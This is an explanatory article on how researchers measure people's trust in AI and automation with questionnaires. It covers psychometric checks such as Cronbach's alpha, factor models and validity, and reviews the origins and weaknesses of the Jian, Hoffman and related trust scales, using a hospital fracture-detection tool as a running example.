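# Measuring trust in AI systems with questionnaires, and what short trust scales miss in high-stakes tools

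## What is trust in an AI system, and how can a questionnaire measure it?

Trust questionnaires are short lists of statements or questions that researchers use to measure how much people trust a machine. Many come from research on factory controls and other automation, and they are now the usual way to measure trust in artificial intelligence (AI). *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use a questionnaire.

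A hospital is trying out an AI tool for finding fractures on X-rays, and after a month a clinician rates her trust in it at 4 out of 5. She may mean that the tool seems accurate, that she would be willing to act on its readings, that she has been acting on them, or only that she tends to get on well with new software. The hospital would respond differently in each case, but her rating is not evidence that the tool is any good, whatever she means by it.

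### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of earlier work, gives the definition most common in research on AI. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter because a clinician who could verify every reading at a glance would not need to trust the tool, and neither would one who had nothing to lose from its mistakes. The second condition is hard to meet in trials that use archived X-rays, because no patient can come to harm.

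An older definition concerns people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. If a manager always punishes people who bring him bad news, his employees can predict his reaction, and for that reason they don't dare bring him any. An employee may also cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if she knows that a powerful boss would punish any betrayal. A clinician who follows the fracture tool because hospital rules require it is in a similar position.

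Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that researchers who study automation usually define trust as an attitude, while those who study relations between people usually define it as a willingness. The two definitions are fairly easy to reconcile. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, adds risk: a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk, and the result is the intention that Mayer and colleagues call trust. A clinician might therefore hold one attitude towards the tool but be willing to follow it on a wrist and not on a neck, where the perceived risk is higher.

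Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. In Lee and See's words, "trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on it.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system and depends on qualities such as its accuracy. Users can only estimate it, and their estimate is called perceived trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues divide this estimate into ability, benevolence (whether the other party means well) and integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles). For automation, Lee and See instead use performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). People also differ in their propensity to trust, a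 stable general tendency that matters most before they have experience with a particular system.

| Term | What it is | Example in the hospital | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | A property of the tool | The tool finds 92 of 100 confirmed fractures | Test the tool against known diagnoses |
| Perceived trustworthiness | The user's estimate of that property | "The tool is accurate" | Questionnaire |
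| Propensity to trust | The user's general tendency | "I usually trust new software until it fails me" | Questionnaire before first use |
| Trust | An attitude towards this tool | "I can count on the tool when a case is hard" | Questionnaire |
| Reliance | Behaviour | The clinician changes her diagnosis to match the tool's | Record of decisions |

Existing questionnaires do not keep these concepts separate. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, matched sixteen kinds of self-report measure to the parts of Mayer and colleagues' model. Seven mixed perceived trustworthiness with trust, and two captured perceived trustworthiness without trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who look up health information with chatbots, combines eleven items into one measure of "general trust", which covers beliefs about the chatbot as well as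 intentions to rely on it, share information with it and follow its advice. Two people could therefore get the same score, one because they think highly of the chatbot and the other because they are ready to act on what it tells them.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so did not benefit from them. Researchers call these over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

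A trust rating of 4 out of 5 can't be converted into a percentage of correct readings, so a single rating can't establish calibration even when the hospital knows the tool's accuracy. Ratings of several tools, or of one tool on easy and hard X-rays, are more useful because they show what Lee and See call resolution, which is how much trust rises and falls with capability. If the tool reads wrists far better than ribs but clinicians rate it 4.1 for wrists and 4.0 for ribs, their trust has poor resolution.

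Lee and See define distrust as trust that falls short of what the system can do. Scharowski and colleagues instead treat it as a separate attitude that can coexist with trust. Their example is a person who happily lets a chatbot write poems but double-checks every scientific reference it supplies. On this view, distrusting a bad system is as desirable as trusting a good one.

### From answers to a score

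Psychologists call an attitude such as trust a latent variable because nobody can observe it directly. They infer it from what people do or report. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a questionnaire for this purpose. The developers define the attitude, write three or four times as many items as they need, ask three to ten experts to review them, and interview five to fifteen people from the target group to find out how they understand the wording. They then give the items to a large sample and keep the ones that work best. The procedure is based on the idea that if trust influences the answer to every item, the answers should rise and fall together.

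Most trust items are statements with five or seven ordered answers, for instance from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). Suppose the clinician gives these answers to four invented items:

- "The tool is dependable": 4
- "I am comfortable acting on the tool's readings": 4
- "I can count on the tool when a case is hard": 3
- "The tool is likely to mislead me": 2

Agreement with the last statement indicates less trust, so the researcher reverses its score by subtracting the answer from 6, one more than the top of the scale, which gives 6 − 2 = 4. The average is then (4 + 4 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 3.75. Averaging evens out some of the errors in individual answers, such as those caused by a misread word. It also gives every item equal weight and treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though strictly speaking the answers only rank levels of agreement.

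Questionnaire developers include reverse-scored items because some people agree with almost anything. A respondent who ticks 4 for every item on a five-point scale gets a trust score of 4 if all the items are positive. If half of them are negative, the same person gets (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, the midpoint. But Stefana and colleagues warn that negative wording confuses respondents and that negative items are worse at separating high scorers from low scorers. The twelve-item Jian scale, the best-known trust questionnaire, has five negative items, and researchers disagree about whether to reverse them or report them as a separate distrust score.

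### Internal consistency

The usual check on a score made of several items is Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how closely the answers to the items agree. In its standardised form

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the mean correlation between pairs of items. For a questionnaire of eight items with a mean correlation of 0.70, the top of the fraction is 8 × 0.70 = 5.6 and the bottom is 1 + 7 × 0.70 = 5.9, so alpha is about 0.95. Textbooks set the lowest acceptable value at around 0.70, and papers often describe anything above 0.90 as excellent.

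However, the formula for alpha does not take into account what the items are about. Eight statements about how attractive the tool's screen looks would also reach 0.95 if the answers correlated at 0.70. Adding items also raises alpha, so twenty items with a mean correlation of only 0.20 give an alpha of 0.83.

Repeating a question has a similar effect. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, advise that a value above 0.90 may mean that some items ask the same question in different words. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, tried to measure this effect using 37 students' answers to three items about wanting to outperform their classmates. The items had an alpha of 0.899. Alkhadim then used software to estimate how much the items overlapped in meaning and removed that share from the correlations, which lowered alpha to 0.793.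 The sample is tiny and the correction is rough, but the mechanism applies to any questionnaire that asks in three ways whether a tool is reliable.

A scale can also have a high alpha when its items measure several different attitudes. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* (Zakariya, 2022) lists the belief that a high alpha rules this out among the common misconceptions about the statistic. *Rejoinder* (Sijtsma and Pfadt, 2021) describes alpha as a lower bound on a score's reliability that does not show how many factors lie behind the items. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, repeats a classic demonstration in which a scale covers three unrelated topics and items on the same topic correlate at 0.30. Alpha rises from 0.28 with six items to 0.64 with eighteen, although the topics are still unrelated.

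Stronger correlations make the problem worse. A questionnaire might have eight items, four on the fracture tool's accuracy and four on how easy it is to use, with correlations of 0.80 between items in the same group and 0.40 between items in different groups. The mean of all 28 correlations is 0.57 and alpha is 0.91, so a researcher who looked only at alpha would see no reason to report accuracy and ease of use separately.

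Alpha also describes the answers of only one sample, and Tavakol and Dennick recommend recalculating it each time a scale is used. A value from students who watched videos does not apply to radiologists.

### Factor models and fit indices

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many attitudes a set of items reflects. A one-factor model assumes that the answers to all the items depend on a single latent variable, the factor, plus some error specific to each item. An item's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. Under this model, two items should correlate at the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

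A two-factor model might assign the positive items to trust and the negative ones to distrust, and let the two factors correlate. The predicted correlation between two items on different factors is the product of their loadings times the correlation between the factors. If trust and distrust correlate at −0.7, two items whose loadings multiply to 0.56 should correlate at 0.56 × −0.7, or about −0.39. If the factors correlate at −1, the model makes the same predictions as a one-factor model with the negative items reversed, and distrust is simply low trust. Whether distrust is a separate attitude therefore depends partly on how close this correlation is to −1.

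In a confirmatory factor analysis the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor, and then compares the correlations that the model implies with the ones in the data. The overall discrepancy is a statistic called chi-square (χ²). As Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner (2023), in *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, explain, the hypothesis of a perfect match hardly ever holds for real data, so researchers measure the size of the mismatch with fit indices instead. Three are standard:

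| Index | What it measures | Usual cut-off for good fit |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a model in which no items correlate | 0.95 or higher |
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Misfit beyond what chance would produce, allowing for the model's complexity | 0.06 or lower |
| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Typical gap between observed and predicted correlations | 0.08 or lower |

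Both CFI and RMSEA start from χ² minus the degrees of freedom (df), because a correct model has an expected χ² equal to df. With N respondents, and with χ²₀ and df₀ for the model without correlations,

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / ((N − 1)·df)]

where a negative difference counts as zero. Say 401 people answer twelve items, a one-factor model with 54 degrees of freedom gives a χ² of 108, and the model without correlations gives 1,146 with 66 degrees of freedom. Then CFI is 1 − 54/1,080 = 0.95, and RMSEA is the square root of 1/400, or 0.05. Both pass.

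The cut-offs are less firm than they look. They come from computer simulations by the statisticians Hu and Bentler. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025) point out in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* that every simulated model had three factors and fifteen items. The indices also shift with sample size, the strength of the loadings and the distribution of the answers, so a cut-off that suits one questionnaire may be misleading for another. Published models often miss the cut-offs. Of 1,011 models that Goretzko and colleagues collected from one assessment journal, about a fifth had an RMSEA above 0.10.

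Sometimes the indices disagree. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) includes a test of an eleven-item scale of trust in AI with two factors, "human-like" trust and trust in the system's functioning. CFI (0.955) and SRMR (0.035) were good, but RMSEA was 0.106, well above the limit. A three-factor version that split human-like trust into benevolence and integrity fitted about equally well, but those two factors correlated at 0.966. The researchers sensibly dropped the split, since respondents were evidently not telling the two apart. Comparing rival models is usually more informative than checking whether one model passes a fixed cutoff.

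When respondents read carelessly and misunderstand negatively worded items, those items can cluster together in a factor analysis and produce a second factor that has nothing to do with distrust. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that wording could explain the two factors they found in the Jian scale, but they argue from theory as well as model fit that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

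### Kinds of validity

Validity is the extent to which an instrument measures what its makers intend it to measure. Researchers gather several sorts of evidence for it.

**Content validity** is the degree to which the items represent the whole attitude and nothing else. A trust scale made up entirely of statements about accuracy would have low content validity, because Lee and See's definition also involves vulnerability. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a broader scale that covers perceived risk and affective (emotional) trust as well as competence and good intentions. Experts judge content validity by reading the items, and statistics cannot replace their judgment.

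**Convergent validity** means that a score correlates with measures of closely related things. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested a new questionnaire that measures how much people feel an AI shares their values. One would expect people who feel this more strongly to trust the AI more. Among 225 respondents, one of the questionnaire's two factors correlated at 0.67 with the part of an established trust scale that covers reliability and competence.

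**Divergent validity** (also "discriminant validity"), conversely, means that a scale correlates weakly with measures of things that ought to be different. In the same study, trust had a correlation of only 0.17 with a general liking for technology. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, by contrast, the trust items had an alpha of 0.953 but overlapped heavily with items on how human the system seemed. The overlap was 0.871 on an index where values near 1 mean that two scales are hard to tell apart, and researchers set the limit at 0.85 or 0.90. A further test favoured treating the two as separate, but a high trust score in that study may still partly reflect how human the translator seemed.

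**Criterion validity** is how well a score predicts the outcome it is meant to predict. For the hospital, that outcome is reliance, and the direct test would be to collect clinicians' trust scores and record how often each clinician follows the tool. Some validation studies use the term for a weaker result. Scharowski and colleagues showed people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that either worked or failed. Trust scores were much higher for the systems that worked, and the researchers counted this as criterion validity. The result is good evidence that the scores respond to visible failures. But the participants made no decisions with the AI, so the result does not establish whether a person with a high score would follow its advice. Even a score that predicted reliance perfectly would not distinguish a clinician who follows the tool only when it is right from one who follows it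 whatever it shows.

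## Which trust questionnaires do researchers use, and where did they come from?

Several questions that researchers still use to measure trust come from experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, in which Muir, Moray and Lee asked volunteers to run a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. The volunteers had to keep the milk between 70 °C and 85 °C, because cooler milk went back to the vat and hotter milk burned and was wasted. They could set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and the experimenters sometimes made the pump or its display inaccurate.

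Muir based her theory on research into trust between people, according to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). A well-known model of trust between romantic partners held that it rests first on a partner's predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith that the partner will be caring in situations the couple has not yet faced. Muir expected trust in machines to grow in the same order. Her operators rated each quality by marking a 100-millimetre line from "not at all" to "extremely high" in answer to a question such as "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?"

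In the experiment that Muir and Moray published in 1996, faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability and finally predictability, the reverse of the expected order. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve students in Japan and found that dependability predicted trust best from the start. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 paper on this repeat as a failed replication. Lee had to exclude three students who crashed the plant, which left a very small sample of nine. The students' ratings of the pump's competence and of its "responsibility", which were meant to measure different things, correlated at 0.79.

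John Lee and Moray used four questions, on predictability, dependability, faith and trust. Kohn and colleagues note that the predictability and dependability ratings mirrored the trust ratings, which may be why many later researchers kept only the trust question. Lee and Moray also had operators rate their confidence in running the plant by hand, because they theorized that people leave a task to a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In four experiments for his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) found that trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the automatic controllers.

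### How Jian, Bisantz and Drury built their scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury objected that earlier questionnaires reflected their makers' theories. Researchers had also assumed, without checking, that distrust is the opposite of trust and that trust in a machine resembles trust in a person. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, describes three experiments meant to test both assumptions and produce a questionnaire. The journal version appeared in 2000.

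The researchers began with 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English marked each word as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The students also wrote their own descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied more words. The researchers then dropped words that most of the students considered irrelevant, and words such as "assertion" that some linked to trust and others to its absence. They made an exception for words from earlier questionnaires, so they kept "familiarity" although the students had rated it as unrelated to trust. The final list had 96 words.

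In the second experiment, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some rated the words for trust in general, some for trust between people, and some for trust in automated systems. The results were similar for all three. "Trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability" were among the top five trust words each time, and for automated systems "familiarity" was too. The researchers kept the 15 words most closely related to trust and the 15 most opposed to it.

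Thirty more students then rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of these words on a seven-point scale from "totally different" to "almost the same". Only ten of them compared the words as terms related to trust in automated systems (for example, "love" with "sneaky"), and the items of the trust scale are based on those ten people's answers.

Jian and colleagues grouped the words by cluster analysis, in which a computer starts with each word in its own group and keeps merging the two most similar groups until only one is left. Researchers must choose which stage of the merging to use. Jian and colleagues had found between 11 and 13 groups in a factor analysis of the earlier ratings, so they chose a stage with a similar number, 12, and wrote a statement for each group. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

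| Words in the group | Item | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| betray, cheat, deception, falsity, lie, misleading, phony | The system is deceptive | Distrust |
| sneaky, steal | The system behaves in an underhanded manner | Distrust |
| distrust, mistrust, suspicion | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | Distrust |
| beware | I am wary of the system | Distrust |
| cruel, harm | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | Distrust |
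| assurance, confidence | I am confident in the system | Trust |
| security | The system provides security | Trust |
| honour, integrity | The system has integrity | Trust |
| fidelity, loyalty | The system is dependable | Trust |
| friendship, honesty, love, promise, reliability, trustworthy | The system is reliable | Trust |
| entrust | I can trust the system | Trust |
| familiarity | I am familiar with the system | Trust |

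Some of the items differ greatly in meaning from the words they were based on. For example, the words behind a statement about reliability include "love" and "friendship". In the HRI Scale Database, where experts grade questionnaires for research on people and robots, the Jian scale scores 46%, or 6 points out of 13. According to the database's entry, participants rated single words, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements. The paper also contains no definition of trust and no test of the scale's reliability or validity.

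Nobody in the three experiments operated a machine, either. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by letting a system's performance get worse and checking whether operators both relied on the system less and gave it lower ratings.

### Why trust and distrust share one line

The scale treats distrust as the opposite of trust because of a result from the second experiment. One group rated how closely each of the 96 words related to trust, and another group rated how closely each related to distrust. For automated systems, the two groups' average ratings correlated at −0.95, meaning that words rated close to trust tended to be rated far from distrust. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust lie on a single dimension and do not need separate questionnaires.

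But this correlation reflects how participants judged the meanings of words. None of them rated the same machine for both trust and distrust. The clinician with the fracture tool knows that "confident" and "wary" are near opposites, but she may still be confident in the tool for wrist fractures and wary of it for neck fractures. To find out whether people can hold both attitudes at once, researchers have to ask the same people both kinds of question about the same system, as Scharowski and colleagues did when they found two factors in the scale.

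### Longer scales and scales for robots

Other questionnaires differ from the Jian scale in length, in what respondents judge and in the kinds of machines they cover. Most are for automation or robots, but *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) presents one for members of the public who use medical AI.

| Questionnaire | Items | What respondents judge | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
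| Lee and Moray (1990s) | 4 | Predictability, dependability, faith, trust | Automated plant |
| Jian scale (2000) | 12 | Signs of trust and of distrust | Automated systems in general |
| Madsen and Gregor (2000) | 25 | Reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, personal attachment | Computer decision aids |
| Schaefer (2016) | 40, or 14 in the short form | How often a robot will behave in certain ways | Robots that work with people |
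| Körber (2019) | 19 | Reliability and competence, understanding, familiarity, developers' intentions, trust | Automation |
| Malle and Ullman (2021) | 16 | Performance and morality | Robots |
| Larasati and colleagues (2025) | 16 | Eight factors, including certification and user autonomy | Lay users of medical AI |

Of the older questionnaires, Madsen and Gregor's is the closest fit for a tool like the hospital's. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* quotes their definition of trust, which already referred to "an artificially intelligent decision aid" and included a willingness to act on its recommendations. The supplement also prints the items, and those on faith cover believing the system's advice without knowing that it is correct and believing the system over oneself when in doubt. A clinician who strongly agreed with these would get a high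 trust score, but her answers might equally be a sign of over-reliance. According to Larasati and colleagues, the scale had an alpha above 0.94 but poor criterion validity.

Schaefer's respondents estimate a percentage for each item. The items complete the question "What % of the time will this robot…" with endings such as "function successfully", "follow directions" and "know the difference between friend and foe". Researchers can compare these estimates with a tool's actual performance, which they can't do with ratings on an agreement scale. If a clinician expects a tool to function successfully 90% of the time and it does so 70% of the time, she has overestimated it by 20 points. However, this makes the item a measure of perceived trustworthiness, and researchers lose the comparison once they average the answer with estimates of how often the robot will be friendly or lifelike.

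Schaefer also offers a 14-item short form, but it is unclear which items it includes. The database's entry, *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), could identify only 11 of them in Schaefer's paper, while the list in the supplement marks 13. Two studies that report using the short form may therefore have used different items.

The makers of these scales also disagree about whether a machine can have good or bad intentions. Mayer and colleagues count benevolence and integrity as parts of a person's trustworthiness, and Jian and colleagues applied similar ideas to machines, with items on underhandedness and integrity. A radiologist may reasonably be unsure what it means to call a fracture tool underhanded. Körber avoids this problem by including items on the developers' intentions, which is close to what Lee and See call purpose.

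Malle and Ullman define trust as accepting vulnerability because one expects a mix of performance (ability and reliability) and morality (honesty, integrity and benevolence) from the other party, according to *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), another entry in the database. Kohn and colleagues add that respondents may skip any item that does not suit the machine. This is sensible, but if one radiologist skips the moral items and another answers them, their overall averages measure different things.

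A later version of Malle and Ullman's questionnaire has 20 items on whether a robot is reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. It scores 23% in the database, against 62% for the original. Such scores partly reflect what a paper reports, because a scale loses a point when an analysis is missing from the paper under review, even if researchers did the analysis (*Why didn't my scale get a 100% rating?*). According to the database entry for the later version (2024), much of the information about its development is in Ullman's dissertation.

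### Questionnaires written for AI

Larasati and colleagues searched for a questionnaire on AI for people without expert knowledge but found none. Most of their starting material came from research on older technology. Five of the six factors they took from the literature match Madsen and Gregor's. They added helpfulness in place of benevolence, reasoning that technology has no intentions.

The researchers then asked lay people what was missing from the list of factors. Fifty-three people recruited online read a story about an AI tool for early breast cancer diagnosis and wrote down the problems and benefits they saw. Eight others discussed the story in a focus group. They wanted an official body to certify the system and wanted to remain free to make their own decisions, so the researchers added both factors to the list.

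The researchers drafted 40 statements from these eight factors. Seven experts rated how well each statement represented its factor, and the researchers kept two per factor. In interviews, nine lay people explained in their own words what the remaining statements meant. The word "vendors" made one of them think of food. Some took "appropriate methods" to mean ethical methods, while others took it to mean the methods a human professional would use or any methods that work. The researchers changed "vendors" to "companies", but kept "appropriate methods" in the final version.

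Next, 300 online participants each watched a two-minute video about a health app, such as one for detecting skin cancer, and rated the app on the 16 statements. The eight-factor model fitted very well (CFI 0.987, RMSEA 0.046), and the whole scale had an alpha of 0.948. Repetition among the statements probably explains some of these results. Both statements on helpfulness are about effective and responsive help, so people could hardly agree with one and reject the other. Other statements combine two claims, for instance that the system suits the user's preferences and that the user would feel a sense of loss without it. Participants also rated how much in control they felt when using the app's functions, though they had only watched a video about it.

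Other recent questionnaires focus on particular kinds of AI or change the format. The PT-LLM-8 is for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the TAIGHA scale is for AI-generated health advice. Researchers have also developed a semantic differential scale for AI, on which respondents mark a point between two opposite words, such as "reliable" and "unreliable". Respondents don't rate their agreement with statements, so a habit of agreeing cannot raise the score. But a respondent who finds a system reliable in one way and unreliable in another has to mark a point in between. The format therefore treats trust and distrust as opposites, an assumption that Jian and colleagues tried to test.

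The word-pair format is old. The supplement's list of questionnaires used in research on people and AI includes a set of word pairs from 1990 for rating celebrities who endorse products. The pairs include "honest–dishonest", "expert–not an expert" and "sexy–not sexy".

Explainable AI, which gives users reasons for its output, has a questionnaire of its own in the eight-item Hoffman scale.

### How often researchers use them

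Most publications on trust in AI use a questionnaire, often one the researchers wrote themselves. Kohn and colleagues reviewed research on automation up to June 2020 and found that such custom questions were the most common measure of trust of any kind. Most were a single item like "How much do you trust this system?" The Jian scale was the most common self-report measure with a cited source. Its generic wording may be one of the main reasons, as Larasati and colleagues suggest, because "the system" can be an autopilot or a chatbot.

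The same review found about thirty measures of trust. Only sixteen rely on self-report, and even these include broad categories such as "custom scales". The others record behaviour, such as how often an operator takes over from a machine, or bodily signals such as heart rate. The count is also out of date, since the review ended before chatbots came into wide use and before the newer scales for AI appeared.

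Kohn and colleagues suspect that some researchers write their own questions because they do not know what is available, and others because the available scales do not meet their needs. A single question is also easier to repeat during a task than Schaefer's forty questions. But results from studies that use different questions are hard to compare, particularly when the researchers also mean different things by trust. The supplement lists eleven definitions of trust from research on AI-assisted decisions. Lee and See's is the most common, but only nine papers, or 11% of those surveyed, use it.

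Researchers who cite a published scale may have given participants an altered version of it. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), on the Jian scale, warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated questionnaire by altering parts of it. Larasati and colleagues found that most studies with adapted questionnaires had either not validated them or had run only one kind of test. A hospital judging whether 4 out of 5 is a high trust rating for a fracture tool would have trouble finding a published score to compare it with.

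## How was the Hoffman scale built, and what do its eight items ask?

The Hoffman scale came out of an explainable AI programme that DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help people "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. Gunning's (2016) briefing for prospective teams, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed a psychological model of explanation as a separate area of work. Clancey, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller were the group that presented such models to the AI researchers.

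In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) assume that a good explanation improves the user's mental model (her understanding of how the system works), which should then lead to appropriate trust and better performance. They propose ways to measure each of these, including the trust scale. *Measuring Trust in the XAI Context* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) is a preprint on trust by the same four researchers, and *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) is the journal version of the whole set of measures.

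The 2018 and 2023 versions of the scale have eight identical items. In 2018 the researchers wrote that the scale assumes "considerable experience" with the tool, and that it is better given after a period of use than right after a first explanation. The 2023 description omits this condition, so researchers who rely on it alone may well give the scale to people who are new to the system.

### How the researchers chose the items

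*Measures for explainable AI* describes the method as taking existing scales apart and "cherry-picking" suitable items. An appendix to the 2018 preprint reviews eight older scales and gives reasons for keeping or rejecting their items.

The Hoffman scale started from four questions in *Does projection into use improve trust and exploration?* (Cahour and Forzy, 2009), a study of nine drivers who used cruise control for the first time on an open road. The drivers' trust fell when they read the instructions, and especially when they watched a film about using the system, because they realised it was harder to use than they had thought. Their trust rose again once they had driven with the system, and the earlier drop did not stop them from using it.

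| Item | Main source | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "I am confident in the [tool]. I feel that it works well." | Cahour and Forzy | Trust, and performance |
| 2. "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable." | Cahour and Forzy | Performance |
| 3. "The tool is very reliable", followed by "I can count on it to be correct all the time." | Cahour and Forzy | Performance |
| 4. The user feels safe that relying on the tool will give the right answers. | Cahour and Forzy | Trust |
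| 5. "The [tool] is efficient in that it works very quickly." | Cahour and Forzy | Performance |
| 6. "I am wary of the [tool]." | Jian scale | Distrust |
| 7. "The [tool] can perform the task better than a novice human user." | Schaefer | Performance |
| 8. "I like using the system for decision making." | Madsen and Gregor | Preference |

Some questions changed meaning when they were adapted for the Hoffman scale. In the 2018 appendix, one of Cahour and Forzy's questions is whether the tool is efficient at what it does, which could cover accuracy and effort as well as time. The Hoffman scale turned it into a statement about speed. Another question was whether the tool is reliable and safe. For a driver on an open road, this partly concerns physical danger, whereas the Hoffman item is about feeling safe that the answers will be right. Schaefer's question about how often a robot would outperform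 a novice became a statement that the tool can outperform one.

Hoffman and colleagues thought that the first four items of the Jian scale, on deception, underhandedness, suspicion and wariness, "all seem to be asking the same thing". They kept only the one on wariness, which had no counterpart in Cahour and Forzy's questions. They also objected to asking about integrity, because nobody had explained what it would mean for a machine to have it.

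Hoffman and his colleagues were less convincing about Madsen and Gregor's item on believing the system's advice without knowing for certain that it is correct. They considered it essentially redundant with an item on whether the user is confident that the tool works well. But a clinician who checks every reading of a fracture tool against a CT scan can be confident that it works well without ever believing a reading she has not checked. The confidence item therefore leaves out the uncertainty that Lee and See's definition requires and that Madsen and Gregor's item includes.

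The 2018 preprint contains no statistical test of the finished trust scale. The researchers asserted that it was reliable because its items overlapped with the Jian scale and resembled Madsen and Gregor's, and they assumed content validity for a similar reason. This is a weak argument. Internal consistency in one set of items does not establish it in another, and Jian and colleagues had not tested theirs. Overlap with older scales may show that the new one covers the same topics, but if the older scales neglect vulnerability, the new one will too.

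The researchers tested their explanation satisfaction scale, a separate questionnaire in the same preprint, more thoroughly than the trust scale. Thirty-five people at a DARPA meeting judged whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary, and eight volunteers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations. The 2023 article no longer explicitly asserts that the trust scale is reliable and has content validity, and it calls for proper psychometric evaluation of all the measures. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, note that the trust scale's makers supplied no psychometric evidence of its validity, though their own later tests of it were mostly favourable.

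### The items one by one

The **confidence** item combines two claims but allows only one answer. A clinician can think the fracture tool works well in general and still lack confidence in it on her own ward, where many patients are small children.

A tool can be **predictable** and still perform badly, for example by missing every hairline fracture. The predictability item also fits diagnosis poorly, because a clinician who could predict every reading would not need the tool. *Measures for explainable AI* raises this point about mental models, noting that if users can predict what an AI will do, it is unclear whether they need it.

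The **reliability** item is the most troublesome of the eight because it combines two claims, that the tool is very reliable and that it is correct all the time. Suppose the tool finds 92 of 100 confirmed fractures and the clinician knows this. She might choose 4 or 5 if she answers the first claim, but she should choose 1, for strong disagreement, if she answers the second. The researchers write in the 2023 article that a machine learning system with a perfect hit rate "seems unlikely".

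An average of 5 on the Hoffman scale requires strong agreement with this item, so a perfect score for any fallible tool is a sign that the user overestimates it. Suppose the clinician answers 1 here because she knows the error rate, and 4 for wariness because she thinks some caution is sensible. Even if she answers 5 on the other six items, she will average only 4.1. A colleague who believes the tool never errs and is not wary at all can reach 5.

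The item on feeling safe when relying on the tool comes closest to Lee and See's definition, because it links a feeling to reliance and to the user's goal of getting the right answer. However, it leaves out what happens if the answer is wrong.

**Speed** has little to do with trust. The fracture tool takes the same few seconds to produce a right reading as a wrong one. A user might have good reasons to value speed, and staff in a busy emergency department might not use a slow tool, but neither is about whether she expects the tool to help her when she could be harmed. Even so, the 22-item scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* includes the item, with "AI" in place of "tool".

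**Wariness** is the only negative item. Agreeing with it could mean that the clinician expects the tool to do harm, or that she intends to check its readings. Checking is good practice for a tool with known weaknesses, but reporting this wariness lowers her trust score.

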